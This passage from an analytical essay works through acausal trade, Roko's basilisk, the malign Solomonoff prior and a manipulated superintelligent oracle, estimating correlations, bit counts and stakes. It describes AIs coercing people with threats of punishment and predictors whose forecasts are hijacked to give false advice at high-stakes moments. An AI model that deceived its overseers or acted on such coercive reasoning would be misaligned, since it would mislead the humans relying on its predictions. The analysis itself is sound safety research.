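Some other agents might be less likely to cooperate if the agent cooperates. Others might cooperate in harmful ways, because the compromise they adopt promotes aims the agent opposes. The table adds both groups to the example with a million partners.

| Group | Number | Change in each one's probability of cooperating | Value to the agent if one cooperates | Contribution |
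|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | 1,000,000 | +0.001 | +0.01 | +10 |
| Agents correlated with refusing | 400,000 | −0.001 | +0.01 | −4 |
| Agents who would help its opponents | 200,000 | +0.001 | −0.01 | −2 |
| The agent itself | 1 | +1 | −5 | −5 |

The total is now −1, so refusing is better. Even without the agents who would help its opponents, the total is only 1, and overestimating the partners' contribution by slightly more than a tenth would reverse the answer.

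Agents with exactly opposite values have little to trade, because whatever helps one harms the other. They could still both gain by giving up efforts that cancel out. Treutlein cites Oesterheld's example of an agent campaigning for its own values, which gives it evidence that others are campaigning for theirs.

Oesterheld doubts that negative correlations are common, because learning that one randomly chosen agent cooperates would probably raise your estimate of how many others do. He also shows that among n agents that either cooperate or refuse, the average covariance between pairs can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), which is almost zero when n is large.

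This limit counts all agents equally, but the gain from cooperating depends on which agents can help. For example, suppose there are two equally large camps with different values, where everyone within a camp makes the same choice and the other camp makes the opposite one. If both choices are equally likely, the average covariance is exactly at Oesterheld's lower limit, yet an agent that cooperates can be certain that nobody in the other camp will. Such camps seem unlikely, but ruling them out requires a claim about how agents reason.

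Positive correlations can also be with the wrong agents. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, finds it plausible that agents correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. When an agent cooperates, correlated agents with the same values are also more likely to make the sacrifice, and each of those sacrifices is a loss by its own standards. With subscripts o for agents with other values and s for agents with the same values, the gain becomes

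$$G=N_o\rho_o b-(1+N_s\rho_s)c$$

In a very large universe the 1 hardly matters, and cooperating is better when

$$\frac{N_o\rho_o}{N_s\rho_s}>\frac{c}{b}$$

Suppose there are two equally common value systems, and each cooperator gives up 1 unit of value by its own standards to provide 100 units by the other's. Cooperating is then better if the ratio of the correlation across value systems to the correlation within them is more than 0.01. The case for cooperating is robust if an analyst can defend a ratio of at least 0.05, but not if the ratio might be 0.001. Doubling the size of the universe doesn't change these results.

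### Treutlein's model of cooperation under uncertainty

Treutlein's model replaces these groups with types, which represent an agent's values and circumstances. An agent of type t gives any other agent a probability p(t′ | t) of being type t′. When there are many agents, a compromise benefits type t if

$$\sum_{t'\neq t}p(t'\mid t)\,(\text{gain from type }t')\ \geq\ p(t\mid t)\,(\text{loss from own type})$$

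If an agent is certain that everyone shares its type, it has nothing to gain from trade. Treutlein also considers agents that don't reason in the way acausal trade requires. In a large population, doubting that a type cooperates has the same effect as giving that type less weight.

In his main example, each of two types can divide its resources between its own aims and the other's. He uses the Nash bargaining solution as the compromise. In its simplest form, this is the outcome that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without an agreement. The table shows each side's gain, as a percentage of what it could achieve alone, under two assumptions about how value increases with resources. The logarithmic column assumes a billion units of resources.

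| Probability that another agent is the other type | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9.4% |
| 1% | 0.005% | 0.7% |

With square-root returns, the gain from acausal trade falls roughly with the square of the probability that the partner exists. Stuart Armstrong had found this earlier and called it a "double decrease". An agent that doubts its partner exists expects less help, and a partner with the same doubt also gives less. With logarithmic returns, the gain falls more slowly because the first few resources devoted to an aim are so valuable.

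Every gain in the table is positive, so within this model trading is better at each probability listed. But the model omits uncertainty about which compromise others will choose, and even a slight mismatch could cancel a gain of 0.005 percent. It also assumes that utilities add up across universes, which excludes an agent that cares about average happiness everywhere.

The most relevant assumption is that all agents start with the same prior over types and differ only because each knows its own type. Treutlein says that dropping this assumption could reduce the gains or break the analysis completely. If a paperclip maximizer considers staple maximizers common, but staple maximizers are sure that paperclip maximizers don't exist, the paperclip maximizer would make staples and get nothing in return. Two AIs from unrelated civilizations have no obvious reason to share a prior, so an analyst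 has to vary the partner's prior as well as the agent's.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

These gains count only under evidential decision theory or a similar theory. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, argues that even a small credence in evidential decision theory can determine what an altruist should do. In its version of Newcomb's problem, box A always holds one dose of a lifesaving cure, box B holds either ten doses or none, and the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. Evidential decision theory favors taking only B by 9.9 − 1.1 = 8.8 expected lives, while causal decision theory favors taking both boxes by one life.

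Now suppose N other people face the same choice, and each is more likely by ρ to take one box if you do. This raises the evidential stakes to 8.8(1 + Nρ) lives and leaves the causal stakes at one. If q is your credence in evidential decision theory and the rest goes to causal decision theory, weighting the stakes by credence makes one box better when

$$8.8\,q\,(1+N\rho)>1-q$$

If the credence q is 1 percent and ρ is 0.01, 1,025 correlated people are enough to break even. With the same ρ, the number rises to about 11,000 at a credence of 0.1 percent and about 11 million at a credence of one in a million. Bostrom has estimated that Earth could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length. If that many people faced such choices, taking one box would be better at any credence above about 10⁻¹¹, even if ρ were only a millionth.

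This reasoning assumes that a person should hedge between decision theories. Someone who follows the theory they find most probable would take both boxes at a q of 1 percent, however many people were correlated with them. MacAskill and colleagues give examples in which hedging seems reasonable, but they acknowledge a regress. A rule for hedging is itself a decision theory, so a person could also be uncertain about that rule, and about the rule for handling that uncertainty.

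Like Tomasik's calculation, theirs needs a common scale for the stakes. They argue that a life should count equally under both theories, because the theories disagree only about which probabilities to use. If a life counted 1,000 times as much under causal decision theory, the break-even number at a q of 1 percent would rise from 1,025 to about 1.1 million. If the scale instead made the total stakes of each choice equal under both theories, a 1 percent credence would never be enough.

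MacAskill and colleagues argue that the common scale does not automatically favor evidential decision theory. In their example, you have an evil twin who always makes the same choice as you and gives his winnings to a harmful cause. Because he plays for half as much money, his choice halves the evidential stakes to $4,800, while the causal stakes stay at $10,000.

The direction of the correlations matters more than the credence. If more people tend to do the opposite of what you do, 1 + Nρ can be negative, and evidential decision theory then recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill and colleagues think that most correlations are positive, because you have no particular reason to consider yourself unusual, and that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. So if the class of priors Γ includes both large positive and large negative net correlations, following evidential decision theory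 may be robust although taking one box is not. The same is true of ECL. The wager makes the sum over other agents more important but does not establish whether that sum is positive.

The wager also requires an agent that cares about what happens far away. Someone who wanted the cure only for their own family would gain nothing from other people's choices. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible anywhere in the universe would meet this requirement, even if it isn't kind.

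An infinite universe would contain infinitely many correlated agents, and its total value would be infinite whatever anyone did. MacAskill and colleagues therefore compare acts by their expected value within larger and larger regions around the agent. The evidential stakes grow without limit as the region expands, so any credence above zero in evidential decision theory is eventually enough for its recommendation to prevail. But the result can change if the same people, with the same welfare, are in different places. If location is not allowed to matter, and some other plausible assumptions hold, many infinite worlds cannot be compared, and the wager may then give no answer.

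### Roko's basilisk

Correlated agents can also threaten each other. What each side gets from a bargain depends on what would happen without a deal, so an agent can get better terms by making that outcome worse for the other side. Treutlein shows that if the bargaining solution takes such threats into account, some agents can end up worse off than if nobody had cooperated. He thinks coercion should not matter in ECL, where nobody makes an explicit threat, but he leaves the question open.

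The best-known acausal threat comes from a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong by a user named Roko. Roko suggested that a future AI might want people to have built it sooner, and might therefore punish those who foresaw it and didn't help, or punish simulations of them. Anyone who expected this would have a reason to help. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after a mythical creature that kills with its gaze, because the idea supposedly endangers only people who know about it.

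Once the AI exists, punishing people cannot make it exist sooner. The threat therefore requires an AI that sticks to a policy of punishing, and people whose behavior depends on whether it has that policy. But people today cannot inspect the AI's code, so they would be equally afraid if it were never going to punish anyone. The AI thus gains nothing by carrying out the threat.

To compare yielding with refusing, let H be the harm that a threatener inflicts on someone who refuses, and c the cost of yielding to a threat. Let q_Y be the probability that it threatens someone with a policy of yielding, and q_N the probability that it threatens someone with a policy of refusing. Rivals who inflict the same harm for yielding have a probability of r. If the threatener carries out its threats, a policy of yielding is better when

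$$q_N H>q_Y c+rH$$

The table assumes that H is 100, c is 1 and q_Y is 0.2.

| q_N | r | Expected loss from refusing | Expected loss from yielding | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 20 | 0.2 | Yield |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 20 | 25.2 | Refuse |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 10 | 5.2 | Yield |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Refuse |

Roko's basilisk demands help before anyone can know whether it will exist, so people who help lose c for certain. Helping is then better only when q_N − r exceeds c/H, a condition of the same form as the one in the standard example. The possibility of an AI that punishes people for helping the basilisk can reverse the answer, as the possibility of other gods can in Pascal's wager.

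An AI that punishes people for not building it may be more likely to exist than one that punishes people for building it, because only the first gives people a reason to create it. This is a reason to take its threat seriously, but many different AIs could make the same threat. Suppose ten equally probable AIs would each punish people who did nothing, and punish those who helped a competitor even more. Helping one of them avoids one punishment but makes the other nine worse. Refusing to help any of them is better if helping one would increase each of the other nine punishments by more than a ninth of the one avoided, even if helping took no money or effort.

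For the basilisk, refusing is robust if no prior in Γ makes q_N exceed r by more than c/H. As with Pascal's mugger, a rough balance between rivals is not enough if punishments can be unlimited. The analyst then needs a reason why the AI would not carry out the threat at all, such as people's inability to inspect its code.

### Whether refusing removes the incentive

A common reply to threats is a policy of never yielding. If a threatener would lose a lot by carrying out a threat and can predict that its target will refuse, it has no reason to make the threat. This lowers q_N, but q_N may have to fall a great deal before refusing is the better policy. Without rivals, q_Y must be more than H/c times q_N. That factor is 100 in the table, and it would be a million for a harm a million times as bad as yielding.

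*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* questions whether a fixed policy can have so much influence. The post considers a policy of making fair demands and rejecting unfair ones, which works if nearly every capable agent adopts it or if the other side adjusts to it. But an agent that adopts this policy refuses to adjust, for fear of exploitation. The other side might also refuse to change its demand, expecting many agents to give in.

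Suppose a threatener cannot tell which targets will refuse. It gains 1 from each target that yields and loses 0.01 by punishing each one that refuses, so threatening everyone is worthwhile if more than about 1 percent yield. One agent's refusal hardly affects that share, so a policy of refusing protects an agent only if enough others refuse too. An evidential agent could count its own refusal as evidence that others will refuse, but it would then need the same correlation estimates as in ECL.

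Even capable AIs may reason differently about bargaining. They could share a decision theory but differ in how they model the situation or in their priors about whom they might meet. The post's author expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but doesn't think this follows from their intelligence alone.

Suppose two AIs each choose whether to insist on a larger share. Insisting gains 1 if the other gives way and loses 9 if both insist, while giving way yields 0. An AI does better to insist if it puts the chance of the other giving way above 0.9. If both put it at 0.95, both insist and lose 9, although each has maximized expected value under its own prior. Observing the other's demand would correct the mistake, but an AI may deliberately ignore that information, because an agent that waits to see a demand can end up having to accept it. An analyst can robustly predict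 that the AIs will avoid conflict only if, for every pair of priors they might have, at least one AI puts the chance of the other giving way below 0.9.

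## The universal prior and predictions shaped by simulators

Distant agents might also influence a decision by distorting the forecasts behind it. This worry concerns the universal prior, the formal prior that Yudkowsky thought would leave an AI open to Pascal's mugging. The prior comes from a theory of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff invented in the 1960s. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* describes the theory as Bayesian updating on a mixture of all computable probability distributions.

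Each hypothesis is a computer program that prints a string of bits, such as the data from a camera. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* gives the usual weight of a hypothesis as 2 to the minus the length of its shortest encoding. The probability of a string x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

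Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, and U is the reference machine, which works like a programming language for the programs. To predict what follows 0101, one compares the probabilities of 01010 and 01011.

A 500-bit program has 2²⁰, or about a million, times the prior weight of a 520-bit program, even though 20 bits is less than three typed characters. Running time doesn't affect the weight, so a short program that simulates an entire universe before printing anything outweighs a slightly longer one that answers at once.

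### Christiano's argument

In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that agents inside some of these programs could take control of the prior's predictions. The argument has five steps.

1. A short program can simulate a huge universe with simple laws. Agents with goals probably evolve somewhere in it and eventually control much of it.
2. Some of these agents discover how simple their laws are. They realize that their universe has a high weight in the universal prior, and that their behavior could affect anyone who uses that prior to make decisions.
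3. They guess which parts of their universe a short program would read as its output, and write their message there.
4. At first the message correctly predicts what the decision-maker will observe, so their program keeps its weight as data arrive.
5. When an important decision comes up, they write a false prediction that serves their goals.

The intended model is a program that simulates our universe and reads off the camera. It prints the same bits as the manipulators' program until the fifth step, so the data before then cannot change the ratio of the two programs' probabilities.

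*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) illustrates why such a roundabout program might be the shortest by imagining a version of Python in which programmers must type every letter ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program in it is to call the built-in function that runs ordinary Python, because text passed to that function needs no repetition. Similarly, the shortest program that outputs our camera's data might simulate another universe whose inhabitants simulate ours.

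### Counting the bits

The intended model has to specify our universe, the camera's place in it, and a way of reading the camera's data as output. Let I be the total number of bits this takes. The manipulators' program has to specify their universe (w bits) and an output channel they control (c bits). It also needs d bits because only some such universes contain agents who make the attempt. If 1 in 1,000 do, d is about 10.

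Finally, the program must single out our camera among everything the manipulators might imitate. This would take I bits if they chose targets at random from the whole prior. But they care only about important decisions, which saves them s bits. The prior ratio of the manipulators' program to the intended model is therefore

$$2^{\,I-(w+c+d+I-s)}=2^{\,s-w-c-d}$$

The manipulators have the advantage only if s is greater than w + c + d, no matter how hard it is to locate one camera on one planet, because the length of the intended model cancels out.

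Xu suggests that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a reference machine that suits a given group of manipulators, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring the other universes and decisions would save the manipulators 30 to 40 bits. Christiano thought the manipulators' share of the prior might exceed one in a million or one in a billion, counting only programs that do something interesting. That puts w + c + d at 20 to 30 bits. Xu estimates about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, for the universe and channel, based on the Game of Life, a simple grid world in which complex patterns can grow. He considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable.

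| Bits for the universe, channel and attempt | Ratio if the manipulators save 30 bits | Ratio if they save 40 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 30 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 80 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹² |
| 128 | 3 × 10⁻³⁰ | 3 × 10⁻²⁷ |

The manipulators win easily in the first row and have almost no chance in the last. The first two rows use Christiano's figures, and the last two use Xu's, which leave out d. The estimates of w + c + d differ by 108 bits, fewer than it takes to store fourteen typed characters, but the ratios in the table span 35 orders of magnitude.

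Xu still concludes that manipulators probably control a significant part of the prior, because he thinks they have much more room than this. He thinks the observations of someone using the prior for an important decision contain at least a megabyte of information, or 8 million bits, which makes a few hundred bits for a universe trivial. But the extra room helps the manipulators only if no honest program can save the same bits.

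### An honest program with the same advantage

Michael Cohen, who designed the pessimistic agent with Hutter, argued that an honest program could contain a direct instruction to consider only data that matter to important decisions, and would then predict those data correctly forever. This program and the manipulators' program need the same number of bits to single out our camera, so the comparison depends on whether it takes fewer bits to write the instruction or to produce agents who decide to follow it.

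Cohen estimated each part in a discussion with Christiano. The low and high figures are the ends of Cohen's 50 percent range for what each estimate would be after another hour of thought.

| Part of the program | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 10 | 18 | 50 |
| The program has not yet printed anything | 10 | 18 | 30 |
| The agents correctly guess a channel they control | 18 | 40 | 150 |
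| They decide to imitate important data | 8 | 15 | 35 |
| They decide to make a false prediction later | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| **Manipulators' total** | 47 | 96 | 277 |
| **Honest program** | 18 | 30 | 100 |

By Cohen's best guesses, the honest program is 66 bits shorter, which favors it by about 7 × 10¹⁹ to 1. If each figure can vary independently within its range, the ratio of the manipulators' prior weight to the honest program's runs from about 10⁻⁷⁸ to 10¹⁶. But Cohen said the ranges were fairly correlated. If all the figures moved together from low to high, the honest program would always be shorter, by 29 to 177 bits. Whether his conclusion is robust therefore depends on how the errors are related.

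Christiano disputed several rows. The two decisions together take 20 bits, so only about one in a million such civilizations would make the attempt, a fraction he found surprisingly low, though not indefensible. He also thought the program could more simply search many universes for a signal that agents would create on purpose than search for important decisions. Cohen agreed that this would save bits, but tentatively put the saving at no more than 8 to 15. He also lowered his estimate for the channel from 40 to 25 bits, which would still leave the honest program ahead by 51 bits.

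Cohen and Christiano disagreed most about the output channel, the part of a simulated universe that is read as the program's predictions. Cohen pointed out that agents inside a program cannot see what it prints. For every program that prints a 1 in some situation, an equally long one prints a 0, and the agents cannot tell which one they are in. Intelligence and effort therefore do not help them guess. Christiano replied that the intended model also depends on one particular reading rule being right. He supposed, for illustration, that a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of possible rules read a given camera on Earth, while 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ read the most energetic events in the universe, which an advanced civilization could control. That would give the civilization a 400-bit advantage over the intended model, and he added that it could write to many channels at once.

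An attempt also need not use much of a civilization's resources. If the civilization acts on the plan with a probability of only 1 percent, its program loses less than 7 bits. If the manipulators started with an advantage of 1,000 to 1, halving their weight would reduce their share only from 99.9 to 99.8 percent.

### Would the manipulators know what to do?

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (nostalgebraist, 2024) raises a more basic doubt. No computer can calculate the universal prior, because that would require knowing what every program eventually prints. So although agents inside a program could influence the prior, they cannot simulate anyone who uses it. They can simulate people who use a practical approximation, but they could not influence them, because a practical method would favor fast programs, and a program that has to simulate whole galaxies before its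 inhabitants can send a message is extremely slow.

Simulating these users is also difficult because, if their method runs the agents' own program, the agents have to simulate a world that simulates them. Each level runs slower than the one above it. By the time the simulation reaches the moment when someone reads the agents' message, that moment may be far in the agents' past.

One commenter answered that influencing a search takes much less computation than carrying it out, just as an expert on a panel of ten can guess how a government will decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government. He also thought it reasonable to assume, as theorists often do with idealized models, that the agents find a good approximation. nostalgebraist replied that some systems behave quite differently with a tiny error than with none, so an exact model can mislead about every real case. Nobody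 in the exchange had a formal model that could settle this. In the bit count, this doubt makes d larger and s smaller, possibly by enough that the argument fails.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) explains that he used to think that if the universal prior gives simulators a high probability, then so should we, and their influence is not an attack. He changed his mind because the prior's hypotheses do not include the assumption that a predictor is part of the world it predicts. Under the prior, the data could come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, and specifying that they come from a robot's sensors takes extra bits. Agents who care only about decision-makers save most of those bits.

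Wyeth quotes another version of this calculation, by Wei Dai. If the real world and the simulators' world have the same laws, the laws cancel, and the comparison is between starting conditions plus a pointer to the real planet and starting conditions plus a pointer to a simulated one. If these are about equally long, each simulation has about as much weight as the real planet, and a trillion simulations together have a trillion times as much, an advantage of about 40 bits. The argument also requires that a fair share of advanced civilizations run such simulations.

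Data can reduce this advantage if simulators are expected to interfere at important moments. A hypothesis that gave interference a probability of one half each time would lose one bit for every such moment that passed without interference. Wyeth thinks someone using the prior would eventually learn that nobody was interfering, but only after many years. Wei Dai answers that the simulators can keep starting new simulations from the latest untouched moment, so their total weight doesn't fall.

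Wyeth now finds no obvious flaw in the argument but lists many conditions that must hold for it to work. The simulators' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and provide a great deal of computing power, and its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes. He guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign "in practice". Charlie Steiner reached a similar view in 2022. He had expected to find too few simple worlds to manipulate all the complicated ones. After roughly estimating the complexities, he decided that the prior was malign, but that this was not a big deal.

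### The choice of reference machine

All these bit counts depend on the reference machine. Any such machine can imitate any other with an interpreter, so changing machines alters the length of every program by at most a constant, but that constant can be large. Xu reports versions of the Game of Life that take 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes in different languages. The longest is 720 bits longer than the shortest. If only the manipulators' program changed in length by that much, the prior ratio would change by a factor of about 10²¹⁷.

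Limit theorems make such constants look harmless. The universal prior's total error, relative to any program that predicts the data correctly, is at most about the length of that program in bits. Averaged over a billion predictions, an extra 720 bits is less than a millionth of a bit per prediction.

The theorems limit the total error but not when it occurs. Until the manipulators make a false prediction, they keep whatever advantage the reference machine gave them. Suppose they have 99.9 percent of the weight and make one false prediction with complete confidence. The correct outcome then had a probability of only 0.1 percent, an error of about 10 bits. Their program loses its weight to the programs that predicted correctly. That error is easily within the limit, but if the prediction concerned whether to start a war, later predictions may not matter.

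*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) finds a related tension between two standard defenses of the universal prior. Defenders answer the objection that the prior depends on the reference machine by saying that different versions converge as data accumulate. They answer the objection that nobody can compute the prior by pointing to computable approximations. But these approximations do not always converge, so someone who relies on the second defense may be unable to use the first.

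An analyst who allows only natural reference machines still needs another reference machine to measure how simple each one is. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asks whether this free choice of machine makes complexity subjective. Until someone justifies one choice, Γ should include the priors from several machines. This makes it hard to reach a robust conclusion about manipulators, because they would target whichever users had a machine that favored them.

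### The manipulated oracle

Matolcsi thinks that the universal prior is a distraction. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), he imagines that humans build an honest, superintelligent oracle to predict the results of their decisions. When aliens demand territory, the humans ask the oracle how likely their president is to approve of the outcome in ten years if they go to war, and if they give in.

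By ordinary reasoning, war would turn out better. But the oracle knows that simulating an oracle at such a moment takes few resources, so it concludes, much as in Bostrom's argument, that it is probably in a simulation. It also concludes that the aliens' values are more common in the universe than human values, so the simulators probably want to help the aliens. They would therefore show the oracle an approving president if it recommended giving in, and a disapproving one if it recommended war. The oracle predicts what it expects to see, and the humans give up their territory.

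This version needs no simple universes or output channels. It relies on the simulators having many copies instead of a short program. Matolcsi thinks the two arguments are otherwise the same, and that asking whether life can arise in very simple Turing machines misses the point, because the simulators could live in a universe like ours.

He blames mainly the question. The humans asked for a probability, although a decision in the real world matters far more than the same decision in a small simulation. Suppose there are a million simulated oracles for every real one. In the real world, the president approves of war with probability 0.9 and of giving in with probability 0.1. In the simulations, the president always approves of giving in and never of war. A plain probability then overwhelmingly favors giving in. But if the real decision matters S times as much as each simulated one, war is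 better when

$$0.9\,S>0.1\,S+1{,}000{,}000$$

That is, S must exceed 1.25 million. S could easily be much greater if the real decision affects the future of many galaxies and each simulation covers a few minutes of an oracle's thoughts.

Weighting by stakes therefore removes much of the problem, but it introduces another ratio to estimate. If S could be anything from a thousand to a trillion, neither choice is robust. Matolcsi acknowledges that some simulated beings might receive large rewards in the universe outside, as in his own proposal, which would lower S, but he still expects real decisions to matter more overall. The weighting also assumes that people want to do as much good as possible across all these worlds, and he has no good answer for selfish people.

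The direction of the effect depends on the balance between simulators who favor the humans and those who favor the aliens. If the two groups were exactly equally common and had the same influence, they would cancel and war would be better for any S. The oracle in the story gives in because it trusts its judgment about whose values are more common. With a million simulations for each real case and an S of 1,000, an excess of less than 0.1 percentage points on the aliens' side would be enough to make giving in the better choice.

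The oracle and the humans may also disagree about whether they are simulated. In Matolcsi's story, a farmer who loses his home objects that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle replies that this would be a good point if he existed. Requiring the oracle to assume that the humans are as real as it is would remove this disagreement. But simulating all of humanity on Earth might still take few resources compared with what the simulators could gain, so the manipulation could continue.

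### What carries over to learned predictors

The bit counts do not carry over to neural networks. The universal prior includes every program, however long it runs, whereas training adjusts a network of fixed size that has to produce its output within a limited time. No such network could simulate a universe from its beginning until life evolved. Commenters on Wyeth's post discussed a computable version of the prior that limits the length and running time of programs. One pointed out that the time limit would usually rule out simulating our own universe as well, so the best-performing programs would use efficient shortcuts instead.

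The problem of hypotheses that agree on all past data does carry over to neural networks. Many networks could fit the same training data but differ in a situation that training never covered, so something other than the data determines which one the developer gets. Christiano's *Better priors as a safety problem* argues that fitting a neural network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, which makes networks generalize in ways people would not endorse. The false prediction could then come from a flaw in the network or from goals it acquired in training, without any simulators.

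A capable learned predictor could also reproduce the oracle's reasoning, since that only requires thinking about simulations and reporting expected observations. It is less clear whether the predictor would do so. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post doubted that an AI based on a language model would accept such a conclusion as naively as the argument requires, because it could notice the manipulation and discount it, as people can. A commenter on Wyeth's post objected that an agent cannot simply decide to distrust its beliefs, because it would need other beliefs to do so.

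Developers have more influence over this than over the reference machine. They can ask a predictor what would happen in the real world instead of what it expects to observe, and check whether its forecasts change when it is first given text about simulators. A change would be evidence that the predictor reasons like the oracle in the argument. No change would be weaker evidence that an important decision is safe from such reasoning, because the simulators in the argument care about important decisions and the predictor might recognize that the test doesn't involve one. Matolcsi thinks that none of this will probably matter in the near future, and that there are more ordinary reasons why relying on an oracle's predictions is dangerous.
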